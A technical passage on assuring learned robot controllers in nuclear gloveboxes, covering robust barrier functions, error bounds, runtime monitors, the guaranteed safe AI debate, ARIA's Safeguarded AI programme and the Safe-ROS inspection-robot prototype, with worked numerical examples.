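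The plant model predicts only part of dh/dt, and the model's error contributes the rest. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, allow for this by subtracting a compensation term σ from the prediction:

(predicted dh/dt) − σ ≥ −αh

If the error can reduce dh/dt by at most σ, the real system also satisfies the first condition.

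For the glovebox arm, let h be the distance to the window beyond the required margin. If the margin is 2 centimetres and the arm is 12 centimetres from the glass, h is 10 centimetres. Let u be the commanded approach speed and w the error in that speed, positive when it carries the arm away from the window. Then

dh/dt = −u + w, with |w| ≤ e

where e is the assumed bound. This is a bound on speed, whereas ε limited the error in each step. Dividing by the length of a step converts one into the other. At 100 steps a second, an error of 0.1 millimetres per step is 0.01 metres per second.

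The worst allowed error is w = −e. With a gain of 1 per second, the condition becomes −u − e ≥ −h, or

u ≤ h − e

with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. The learned controller can propose any speed it likes, and a few lines of ordinary code reduce the speed to h − e if the proposal is higher. The proof therefore covers the arm's approach to the window without any analysis of the network. With several walls and joint limits, the code has to satisfy several such conditions at once. The usual solution, which *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) describes for robot arms, is to solve a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

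### When the bound is wrong

If the controller keeps asking to approach as fast as the rule allows, h settles where the commanded speed and the error cancel out.

| Assumed bound e | True error | Where h settles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m/s | None | 1 cm | Safe |
| 0.01 m/s | 0.01 m/s towards the window | 0 cm | Safe, with nothing to spare |
| 0.01 m/s | 0.02 m/s towards the window | −1 cm | Margin breached |
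| 0.05 m/s | 0.01 m/s towards the window | 4 cm | Safe, but the arm cannot reach items closer in |

With e at 0.01, the arm stops commanding an approach when h reaches 1 centimetre, and the rule commands a retreat as soon as h falls below that. An error within the bound can therefore carry the arm through the last centimetre but no further.

In the third row, the true error is twice the assumed one. The distance h changes at the rate −(h − 0.01) − 0.02, which equals −h − 0.01, so h tends to −0.01 metres. At that point the rule commands a retreat of 0.02 metres per second, which exactly cancels the error. The arm ends up a centimetre inside the margin, although the proof contains no mistake.

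In this case the arm is still a centimetre from the glass, because the required margin was 2 centimetres. A steady error of 0.03 metres per second would bring it into contact. Alan and colleagues derive a general formula for this loss of safety. For the glovebox arm, the lowest value of h is (e − p)/α, where p is the largest true error. A dutyholder can use the formula to calculate how wrong the bound could be before the arm touches the window, which is more informative than knowing only that the guarantee no longer applies.

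They also simulated a 2-kilogram weight balanced on a one-metre rod while a sideways force of up to 2 newtons pushed it. With the correct bound, the controller kept the weight within its safe range of angles and speeds. With half the correct bound, the weight left that range. With double the correct bound, the weight stayed safe, but the controller confined it to a smaller range than necessary.

### Caution costs reach and time

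If the engineers raise e to 0.05 metres per second as a precaution, the arm cannot begin an approach from h = 5 centimetres, because the permitted speed there is zero. In a glovebox with a floor of 100 by 60 centimetres and a 2-centimetre margin along every wall, a bound of 0.01 metres per second puts about 15% of the floor out of reach, and raising it to 0.05 increases that to 34%. The arm cannot reach items right against a wall with either bound, so someone has to move them another way or justify a separate rule for them.

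The rule also slows the arm. With e at 0.01 and no actual error, the arm takes about three seconds to move from h = 20 centimetres to h = 2 centimetres, compared with 0.7 seconds at a constant 250 millimetres per second.

Raising the gain reduces both problems but requires the arm to brake harder. With a gain of 5 per second, the arm stops only 2 millimetres outside the margin, and a true error of 0.02 metres per second breaches the margin by only 2 millimetres. When h is 10 centimetres, however, the arm may travel at almost 0.5 metres per second, and it then has to slow down at about 2.5 metres per second squared, which is more than the 2 metres per second squared assumed in the earlier stopping rule. If the motors cannot slow the arm that quickly, its speed error exceeds e and the guarantee fails.

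A better way is to reduce the error. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) points out that a controller designed for the worst case must be more cautious than one with the true model, and proposes learning the unknown quantities during operation. The glovebox arm could assume that every item has the maximum permitted weight until the wrist sensor has weighed it, then use a smaller bound for the rest of the movement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) similarly estimates the unmodelled disturbance from data, for a controller trained by trial and error. The safety guarantee then depends on the estimate, so the engineers still need a bound on its error.

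Some recent methods do not need a value for e. *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds a resistance term to the barrier condition. A simple, similar rule for the glovebox would be u ≤ h − 0.0001/h. The last term grows without limit as h approaches zero, so it eventually outweighs any steady error. An error of 0.02 metres per second, which made the arm breach the margin before, now leaves it about 4 millimetres outside the margin.

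However, the arm has to be able to retreat as fast as the error pushes it forward. If a fault pushes it forward at 0.5 metres per second and the motors can pull it back at only 0.25, no formula will keep it out. The method replaces a stated bound on the error with an assumption about the motors, which may be easier to check. Wang and colleagues tested their method in two simulations, neither of a robot arm.

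### From the equation to a robot

The glovebox calculation assumes the arm moves at the commanded speed, apart from a small error. Real motors take time to respond, but most robot arms have a fast inner control loop that makes the joints follow speed commands closely. According to *Grasp Execution Without a Planner*, a barrier on commanded speeds carries over to the arm's full dynamics if the inner loop's tracking error decays exponentially. The region where safety is guaranteed then shrinks by an amount that depends on the tracking error.

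*Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies this to a heavy-duty arm working near a wall and a ceiling. It places the barriers a set distance inside the physical surfaces and tightens every condition by a bound on the error in joint speed. The researchers derived that bound from the arm's recorded response and fixed it before the verification run, which is good practice because it prevents anyone from adjusting the bound to fit the result. Fixing it in advance does not show that it would also cover a different load or a worn joint.

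*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports another test, in which a person remotely steered a humanoid robot's hand towards an obstacle. The barrier software diverted the hand in all four runs. The paper concludes that the method can ensure safety "with an appropriate choice" of the setting that determines how much disturbance the software allows for. The test supports that conclusion only weakly, because four successes rule out only failure probabilities above about 53% at 95% confidence, and the next user cannot tell from the result which setting is appropriate.

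The rule also depends on h, which the arm has to measure. If the measured distance could be 5 millimetres too large, the engineers can subtract 5 millimetres before applying the rule, and the arm then stops 5 millimetres further out. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) note in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* that the standard method requires exact knowledge of the state, which real systems often lack. They develop a version that engineers can design without knowing how large the measurement uncertainty is.

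### How a small error grows

The barrier rule uses a new measurement of h at every step, so earlier errors do not accumulate. But engineers often have to predict further ahead. For example, before the arm moves towards the window, they may want to know that it could still brake in time, which means predicting its path until it stops.

Let δ be the distance between the predicted state and the real one. It grows for two reasons. The model's error adds up to e every second, and the equations of motion may drive two nearby states further apart, at a rate of at most Lδ. (L here describes the equations of motion, not the smoothness of the model's error.) Adding the two effects over a time T gives the limit

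δ ≤ (e/L)(exp(LT) − 1)

van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, use this formula to work out how much clearance a predicted path needs. The following figures take e as 0.01 metres per second.

| Time ahead | Limit if nearby states do not separate | Limit with L = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.5 cm | 0.9 cm |
| 1 s | 1 cm | 3.2 cm |
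| 2 s | 2 cm | 27 cm |

These are worst cases, and after two seconds the real arm might be only a few millimetres from its predicted position. But the proof has to allow for the worst case, and a 27-centimetre margin on every side would leave a glovebox arm almost no room to move.

Frequent measurement keeps T short. If the arm measures its position every 0.1 seconds, the formula limits new deviation to 1.1 millimetres before the next reading. The error in the measurement itself grows in the same way, so with a starting error of 2 millimetres, the total after 0.1 seconds is at most 3.5 millimetres. If an item blocks the camera for one second, the limit rises to 4.7 centimetres, so the arm would have to slow down or stop well before then.

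Feedback can limit deviations better than measurement alone, because the controller steers the arm back towards its predicted path. If deviations would shrink at a rate of 2 per second without new error, they never exceed e/2, or half a centimetre, however far ahead the engineers predict. Van Wijk and colleagues use this kind of limit in their spacecraft simulation, because backup controllers often bring a system to rest and so tend to reduce deviations.

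In this method, the computer keeps predicting what would happen if a simple backup controller took over. For the glovebox arm, that controller might brake and then hold still. The computer draws a tube around the predicted path, whose width is the limit on δ. It allows the main controller's command only if the whole tube is safe and the path ends in a region where the backup controller can keep the arm indefinitely. Since the computer can check the path only at intervals, it adds a small allowance for movement between checks. The allowance is 1.25 millimetres for an arm moving at up to 250 millimetres per second with checks every 0.01 seconds. The method assumes that the backup controller can hold the arm in the final region against every error within the bound. If a worn brake lets the arm creep, both the assumption and the bound fail.

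### Different guarantees, different assumptions

Engineers can use robust reachability to compute everywhere the arm might go, and also to compute the largest robust safe set. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines this set as all the states from which some controller could keep the system safe forever, whatever the disturbance does within its stated limits. A robust barrier usually certifies only part of this set, so it may forbid safe movements. Computing the full set is much harder for a system with many state variables.

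In tube-based predictive control, the controller plans a path a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step, and plans again. It keeps each path far enough from the walls to leave room for a tube of possible deviations, and a simpler feedback rule holds the real arm inside that tube. This method can make better use of a cramped workspace than a fixed speed rule because the planner looks for a way round obstacles, but the planner must find a safe path every time, within a few hundredths of a second.

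Probabilistic methods allow the error to exceed its bound occasionally, but limit how often. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step (a different ε from the bound on the arm's error), and the controller is safe whenever the model is right, the system stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is only about 37%. Raising that probability to 99.9% requires an ε of about one in a million. The formula also assumes that the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step, whatever happened in the earlier steps. This is a strong assumption for an arm whose grip may be gradually slipping.

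| Method | What it assumes about the model's error | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Robust barrier | It never exceeds the bound | The motors can always deliver the command that the rule requires |
| Robust reachability | It stays within a stated set | The computed sets are small enough to be useful |
| Tube-based predictive control | It stays within a stated set | Feedback holds the arm in the tube, and the planner always finds a plan in time |
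| Probabilistic guarantee | It exceeds the bound with no more than a stated probability | Future conditions resemble those behind the probability |

### Checking the bound while the robot works

The guarantee depends on the bound, so it makes sense to check the bound during operation. The arm's computer can compare predictions with measurements, as a digital twin does, and raise an alarm if the error in the speed exceeds e. The alarm can come before any visible harm, while there is still time to act. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends such checks for software written by AI, and describes a monitor as an "executable representation of an assumption".

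Measurement error limits how quickly the alarm can detect a violation of the bound. Suppose each position reading may be wrong by up to 0.2 millimetres. Over a single step of 0.01 seconds, two bad readings can create an apparent speed error of 0.04 metres per second, four times the bound e, even if the arm is moving exactly as predicted. An alarm set at e would stop the arm constantly. Over 0.1 seconds, the same readings create an apparent error of at most 0.004 metres per second. An alarm set at 0.014 metres per second then never sounds while the bound holds, but always catches a steady error of 0.02 metres per second. By then, the error has moved the arm 2 millimetres, which is well within the margin.

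A sudden fault leaves much less time. If a failed drive sends the arm towards the window at 0.25 metres per second, the check can detect the fault after a single step. By then the arm has moved 2.5 millimetres, and under the earlier stopping rule it needs almost 41 more to stop. An arm that started within 43 millimetres of the glass therefore hits it, even though the check worked perfectly.

Contact is harder still. For the rigid item described earlier, half a millimetre of movement reaches the 50-newton limit. At 0.02 metres per second, that takes 0.025 seconds, a quarter of the time the check needs to confirm a steady error of that size.

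The check also covers only what the sensors measure. If a rod slips in the gripper, the joint sensor readings may match the model perfectly while the end of the rod swings towards a glove. Krentsel and colleagues warn that monitors derived from the same documents as the system can have the same omissions, and recommend adding independent measurements. For the arm, these might come from a camera that tracks the item instead of the gripper.

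Engineers can gain some time by setting a warning level below e, which helps with gradual wear but not with a sudden slip. They also have to choose a response to the alarm that keeps the arm safe even though the model has just proved unreliable.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose using this kind of reasoning for AI safety in general. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In the glovebox example, the world model is the equation for dh/dt with its error bound, the specification is that h never becomes negative, and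 the verifier checks that the rule u ≤ h − e guarantees this.

They argue mainly that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in systems that could do great harm. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using models, but bridge engineers also gained a century of experience with real bridges, and nobody has that much experience with learned controllers.

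Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a programme based on these ideas, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical settings, including the control of physical equipment. It has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains that he stopped the selection of a team to develop specialised machine learning because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities.

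In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, the current director, Nora Ammann, explains that ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools that let AI agents write and check proofs. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects. It cancelled a planned second call for projects on physical systems, but projects from the first call continue. Ammann still lists industrial process control and robotics as possible later applications, and describes a design in which a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller are certified as a single system. The programme ends in late 2027, so a glovebox operator should not count on it for a finished method.

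ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to a failure to model physical systems. The change is therefore not evidence that the original idea was wrong, but the programme will produce less evidence about whether the idea works outside software.

### Can anyone certify the model?

Critics have concentrated on the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world, for which the best available guarantees cover only a rough approximation over a short time. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that internal bugs would not cause its onboard software to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. In one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth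 of the failure risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of the risk.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time directly analysing what could go wrong.

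Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that no model represents the world perfectly but argues that it does not have to. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is inexact, but a proof can rely on it as long as the temperature stays below 50. Engineers need a "sound overapproximation", a model whose range of predictions always includes what happens. The glovebox equation is one if the true speed error stays within e. This answers the complaint that models are inexact, but it does not answer Hatfield-Dodds, because someone still has to show that the range includes everything that could happen.

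A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* doubts that models can be both sound and useful. That doubt is reasonable, because anyone can make a bound sound by making it large enough, and the arm with e at 0.05 shows how quickly that becomes impractical. The commenter also says monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. This is wrong for conditional guarantees, the only kind available here, because the dutyholder needs a monitor to check the condition, which the proof cannot do.

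Krentsel and colleagues conclude that nobody can generally certify that the gap between model and world is closed when the world is open and changing. Reasoning within a model cannot reveal what the model leaves out, and a more detailed model has the same problem. Testing in the real world covers only the conditions that someone tried.

They make an exception for settings with explicit limits. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 pairs of inputs, and a model can include all of them. But the certificate covers only the arithmetic. Timing, power use and behaviour when hot would each need a further model, which would have its own gaps.

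Dalrymple and colleagues also regard limited settings as favourable, and note that engineers already build adequate models by hand where they know or can control the surroundings, as with aircraft controllers. Ammann thinks the approach works best in non-chaotic domains that scientists understand well, and does not recommend it for chatbots. For models that have to come from machine learning instead, *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of work on such models, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

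A glovebox is much closer to the favourable case than a public road. Its walls don't move, engineers can measure the arm, and the operator limits the arm's speed. Dickson points out that someone would have to keep inspecting a machine to confirm that it still matches its proof. That is a serious obstacle for a chatbot on a distant server, but nuclear sites already inspect their equipment routinely. The contents of the glovebox are less favourable because they may be unidentified. It is much easier to defend a proof that an empty gripper keeps clear of the window than one about a gripper holding an unidentified object.

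Even in the easier case, the glovebox differs from the adding circuit because its error bound comes from measurements, which always leave some doubt. In Bloomfield and colleagues' formula, a sound proof reduces y to zero but leaves x, the chance that the claim is wrong. If the dutyholder is 99% confident in the error bound, the expected probability of a breach could still be as high as 1%, even with a sound proof.

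Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but some assumptions are much easier to check than others. A workshop can test in a day whether sample windows survive a push of 50 newtons. Showing that the arm's speed error stays below 0.01 metres per second for years, with any permitted item in any pose, takes far more evidence, so the dutyholder has good reason to rely on the window wherever possible.

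## Limiting the controller with barriers and monitors

Relying on the window is one example of a general approach, in which the dutyholder lets the learned controller do the work but makes the safety claim about something simpler, such as a thick wall, a weak motor or a short program that blocks dangerous commands. Adelard thinks engineers are very unlikely to gain enough confidence in an AI component on its own, so any justification will mainly concern the system around it. The approach works only if the simpler parts can maintain safety whatever the controller does, and if no single fault can defeat several of them.

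### A containment that survives the arm

The 2023 sandbox group discussed what it would take to justify a robotic glovebox that works autonomously. According to ONR and the Environment Agency, the key engineering change would be to replace the glovebox with a containment that withstands every force the arm could exert in a postulated fault. The group also considered reducing the arm's force and designing the system so that the arm cannot hit the containment.

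Weaker motors limit how hard the arm can push, but not how hard it can hit. Suppose the moving part of the arm behaves like a mass m of 10 kilograms, and the window has the stiffness k of the rigid contact described earlier, 100 newtons per millimetre. If the motors stop pushing at the moment of contact, the peak force depends on the speed v:

F = v√(km)

The peak impact force is 50 newtons at 50 millimetres per second but 250 newtons at 250 millimetres per second, five times the 50-newton limit on the motors. The containment therefore needs a speed limit as well as a force limit, and engineers have to test sample windows with impacts as well as steady pressure.

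A hard stop is a solid block that prevents a joint from turning past a certain angle. It needs no power, software or sensors, and an inspector can check its position with a ruler. But that position is fixed. If the stop keeps an empty gripper 5 centimetres from the window, a 30-centimetre rod held in the gripper can still hit the window. A stop placed to allow for the rod puts a wide strip of the floor out of reach. Hard stops are therefore better at protecting the box from the arm's elbow than from whatever the gripper is holding.

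A containment without gloves avoids the risk of a glove tearing, but people can't reach in the usual way to free a jammed arm. ONR and the Environment Agency note that the design would need a system for replacing components such as cameras. They also say that some controls may be available only in new designs and hard to retrofit, which is a serious limitation for a site with hundreds of old gloveboxes.

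Adelard points out that a system with such protection would be just as safe if a random number generator controlled it. The dutyholder still has to show that a learned controller is a better choice than a conventional one, because a tolerable risk is not necessarily as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

### A budget for protection

Where no single measure is strong enough, the dutyholder can combine several. In an illustrative budget, the analysis assumes that the controller fails, as ONR and the Environment Agency advise. A dangerous command from the controller counts as a challenge. If a safety monitor misses one challenge in 100, and the containment gives way in one in 100 of the collisions that follow, the probability of a breach is

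1 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 per challenge

The dutyholder also has to limit the number of challenges. If all 40,000 movements in a year were dangerous, this budget would allow four breaches. A lockout rule can limit challenges without relying on the controller. If staff withdraw the arm once the monitor has intervened ten times in a year, the expected rate falls to about one breach in 1,000 years.

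The lockout rule fails if the monitor has a dead sensor, because the monitor then counts no challenges. Staff can find such a fault only by testing the monitor. Suppose a hidden fault develops once in ten years on average. If staff test every T years, each fault lasts about T/2 years before they find it, so the monitor is out of action for a fraction T/20 of the time. To keep that fraction below 1 in 100, staff must test at least every ten weeks or so, and even that interval leaves no allowance for other kinds of failure.

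The multiplication is valid only if the monitor and the containment fail independently, and they may not. Suppose one challenge in 100 involves a shard of glass, which is easy for a camera to miss and can easily cut a glove. The monitor misses half the shards and 0.5% of everything else, and the containment fails at the same rates. Each still fails about once in 100 challenges overall, but they fail together about once in 400, which is 25 times the budgeted rate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, describe it as well known that engineers cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two protective channels.

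There is a useful exception. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider two channels, either of which can bring a system to a safe state. One is complex, and engineers can claim only that it seldom fails. The other is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may contain no faults at all. If the simple channel is perfect, the pair never fails. If it is not, the worst possibility is that it fails whenever the complex one does. This gives the bound

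P(both fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is not perfect)

Engineers can multiply the two probabilities here because whether a design contains a fault does not depend on which challenge comes next. Suppose a camera-based monitor misses one challenge in 100, and engineers are 95% sure that the simple speed limiter behind it has no faults. The probability that both fail on a given challenge is then at most 1 in 2,000. Parts that wear out need a separate allowance. If the analysis sets the learned controller's failure probability to 1, the controller cannot replace a complex channel such as the monitor, because the whole claim would then depend on the simple channel.

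### Safe-ROS

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) presents a prototype monitor for a four-wheeled robot that does nuclear inspections. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software that lets a robot's programs exchange messages.

Their design has two subsystems. The first finds the robot's position with a laser scanner, plans a path and issues speed commands. The design allows for neural networks in this role, but the prototype uses a conventional navigation program. The second is a safety system with one rule: the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. A short program called an interceptor connects the two. It normally passes speed commands to the motors unchanged, but replaces them with zero when the safety system requests a stop.

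The researchers wrote the rule in structured English, and a tool called FRET translated it into logic. They then used two verification tools.

| Tool | What it examined | Property proved |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF, a model checker | The safety system's decisions | If it believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped |
| Dafny, an automatic prover | A model of the interceptor | After a stop request it outputs only zero speed; otherwise it passes commands on unchanged |

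The first property is weaker than the rule because AJPF cannot express time limits. "Immediately" became "eventually", so a robot that stopped an hour later would satisfy the property. The safety system also records that the robot has stopped as soon as it sends the stop signal, without measuring whether the wheels are still turning.

An assessor would also want to check the proof's set-up. AJPF needs a stand-in for the robot's surroundings that supplies every combination of events. In the extract that Benjumea and colleagues print, the stand-in generates "stopped" at random but never generates "too close". If the full version also omitted "too close", the property would hold trivially, because nothing would trigger the rule.

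The Dafny proof covers a model of the interceptor, but the robot runs a separate Python program. The model lets the robot move again only after a message cancels the stop. Benjumea and colleagues say the real interceptor resumes once stop signals cease, which would need logic that the model does not contain.

In a simulated waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The safety system stopped the robot so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation settings to keep its path away from obstacles. The safety system still intervened several times. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. This is good evidence that the parts work together, but it does not give a failure rate without a count of the trials.

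Benjumea and colleagues did not verify the processing of the laser data, the ROS message system or the operating system. Both subsystems also use the same laser scanner and computer, so one fault could disable both. The researchers say a final version should separate the subsystems, and a simple hardware cut-off could enforce the current rule. They chose software so that the safety system could handle more complicated responses later.

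### When a verified stop comes too late

The stopping rule for the glovebox arm, v × t + v²/2a, also applies to a wheeled robot. The following figures are illustrative.

| Speed | Delay | Braking | Distance needed | Result with an obstacle 5 cm away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.1 s | 1 m/s² | 4 cm | Stops 1 cm short |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.5 m/s² | 6 cm | Hits it at 0.1 m/s |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.2 s | 1 m/s² | 6 cm | Hits it at 0.14 m/s |
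| 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 1 m/s² | 60 cm | Hits it at full speed |

Both proofs hold in all four rows. In the second row, a dusty floor or a worn brake could have halved the braking rate. The robot still hits the obstacle, even though the safety system detects it, requests a stop and records that the robot has stopped, and the interceptor sets the speed to zero.

The dutyholder therefore has to measure the longest delay and the weakest braking, and either limit the robot's speed or make the stopping distance depend on it. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared, a stopping distance of 5 centimetres is enough only at speeds below about 0.18 metres per second.

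The rule also depends on where the laser scanner is mounted. The code in Benjumea and colleagues' paper compares the smallest laser reading with 0.05 metres, and laser readings normally give the distance from the scanner rather than from the robot's bumper. If the scanner sits 20 centimetres behind the bumper and no other software corrects for this, the bumper hits the obstacle before the rule applies.

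### A radiation robot and its assumed probabilities

A monitor can also respond in stages. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues designed such a monitor for a hypothetical robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation (*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, 2025). The robot has no learned component. Its monitor, a "safety wrapper", receives every movement command before the motors do.

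In Patrol mode, the robot travels at full speed. If the radiation rises above one threshold, the wrapper switches to Caution mode and slows the robot. Above a higher threshold, it switches to Emergency Retrieval, in which the robot halts and waits for recovery. The wrapper ignores the operator's commands in both modes. The mission ends early if the battery runs low.

The researchers described the wrapper in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots, and checked it with the model checker FDR4. The wrapper has only 209 states, so FDR4 could explore them all. The check showed that the wrapper never gets stuck and always responds the same way to the same sequence of events. The researchers also wrote properties that require the right speed after each radiation reading and forbid the wrapper from leaving Emergency Retrieval before the mission ends.

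To estimate how often the robot would get into trouble, they used PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities in a model with random events. They had to supply the probability of each event. They assumed that every move carries a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone. If the robot avoids this, there is a 2% chance that the next reading is critical and an 8% chance that it is at the warning level. A full patrol takes four moves, so the chance of entering a forbidden zone on one is

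1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

If the true chance per move were 2%, the answer would be 7.8%. PRISM would calculate either figure correctly but cannot determine which assumption is right. The model also generates each reading at random, regardless of the robot's position, whereas a real hot spot usually stays in one place.

The model has other weaknesses that a reviewer would need to catch. In the printed version, the robot's movement and the wrapper's response are separate steps that can happen in either order, so after a critical reading the robot can move on before the wrapper reacts, and a safe reading may then replace the critical one. One formula is meant to guarantee that critical radiation always triggers Emergency Retrieval. As written, it requires every mission to encounter critical radiation, but more than nine in ten missions in this model never do.

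Abeywickrama and colleagues also wrote software that updates a draft safety argument whenever PRISM's results change. This avoids copying errors, but the software would still transfer results based on wrong assumptions.

### Filtering commands and switching to a backup

Stopping is the simplest response to a dangerous command, but it can leave the robot stuck. The Safe-ROS interceptor blocks all movement while an obstacle is too close, so a robot that stops 4 centimetres from a wall cannot reverse away from it. A filter would block only movement towards the wall. The barrier rule that limits the glovebox arm's approach speed is a filter of this kind.

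A filter can also act on a person's commands, as in the RAICo software that Salivio describes. A site could therefore use a filter with human operators before connecting a learned controller to it. That experience would be useful evidence about the filter's sensors and hardware, but it might not cover all of the learned controller's commands, because a network might issue some that no person would.

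A backup controller takes over completely from the learned controller and is simple enough for engineers to analyse. The monitor has to switch to it while it can still succeed. For example, if the glovebox arm is moving towards the window at 250 millimetres per second, the monitor has to switch early enough for the backup controller to stop the arm before it hits the window.

| What the arm needs room for | Distance |
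|---|---|
| Reacting and braking | 41 mm |
| Movement before the monitor's next check, 0.01 s later | 2.5 mm |
| Error in the measured position | 5 mm |
| Movement while the backup starts up, 0.05 s | 12.5 mm |
| Total | 61 mm |

If the monitor switches only when the arm is 50 millimetres away, even a sound backup may be too late to prevent a collision.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it returns control as soon as the arm is 61 millimetres from the window, the network may repeat the same command and the arm may keep moving back and forth. Engineers can require a larger clearance, such as 100 millimetres, or have a person check first.

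Adelard doubts that a conventional backup could usually take over an AI component's task, because if it could, the operator would have used the conventional system in the first place. It expects a human to take over instead. But the arm's backup only has to keep the arm safe until someone decides what to do, not sort waste. ONR and the Environment Agency recommend allowing enough time for an informed decision. Someone supervising five arms may need several minutes to understand what one of them was doing, so a grip that holds for only 30 seconds without power is not a safe state.

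### What a monitor can see

Adelard groups monitors by what they watch. The glovebox examples in the table are illustrative.

| Type | Glovebox example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment monitor: the controller's inputs and surroundings | Stops work if the lighting is outside the tested range | Simple limits cannot describe every unfamiliar image |
| Health monitor: the network's internal state | Stops the arm when the network's confidence score is low | The score usually comes from the network itself |
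| Behaviour monitor: the controller's outputs | Blocks a command that would bring the arm too close to the window | It cannot recognise every wrong output |

Researchers are developing software that detects inputs unlike the training data. Adelard advises against relying heavily on this software because it also depends on the training data, and making it more sensitive may make the network less accurate. Adelard also warns against using confidence scores in reliability calculations, because they are not probabilities. Controlling the surroundings is sometimes easier. For example, an operator can install bright lights and a light meter instead of trying to recognise every badly lit image.

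Even a good behaviour monitor will fail if it relies on the same faulty sensor data as the controller. Suppose one in five of the arm's dangerous commands occurs because a camera gives the wrong distance to the window. A monitor that uses the same camera will miss all of these, even if its software is perfect, so its failure probability is at least 0.2, compared with the 0.01 assumed in the budget. A monitor that calculates the arm's position from the joint sensors would avoid this problem, although it would still need the length of any item in the gripper.

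Some failures show no sign of danger that a monitor could detect. For example, an arm that puts an item in the wrong container may move slowly, stay clear of the walls and use very little force. Adelard expects monitoring to be hardest for fully autonomous systems. If nobody can judge in advance whether a planned sequence of actions is safe, a monitor can respond only once the system has entered an unsafe state.

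Indirect signs may reveal such problems later. ONR and the Environment Agency suggest watching for more waste or dust than expected. An increase in dust might show that the gripper has started crushing corroded cans.

### Needless stops

A monitor that makes 100 checks a second makes 360,000 an hour. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the arm will stop needlessly about once every three hours. Requiring two alarms in a row would almost eliminate these stops if the errors were independent, though the arm would travel another 2.5 millimetres during the extra 0.01 seconds. But the errors may not be independent, because glare on a camera may last half a second and spoil 50 readings in a row.

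Needless stops also affect safety. Each one may leave an item hanging in the gripper and bring someone to the glovebox, and frequent stops put pressure on staff to relax the limit. The Safe-ROS researchers handled theirs better by keeping the 5-centimetre rule and changing how the robot planned its route.

### When stopping is unsafe

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a stopped robot is not necessarily in a safe state. The right response depends on what the robot is doing.

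| Situation | Effect of cutting the power | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Empty gripper in open space | The brakes hold the arm still | The same |
| Item held above a glove | The item falls if the gripper needs power to hold it | Keep gripping, move clear and lower the item |
| Rod pressed against the window | The brakes may lock the arm with the rod still pressing | Back away slowly |
| Crane carrying a load on a cable | The load swings | Slow down gradually |
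| Inspection robot in high radiation | The robot stays there until someone recovers it | Drive out by a known route |

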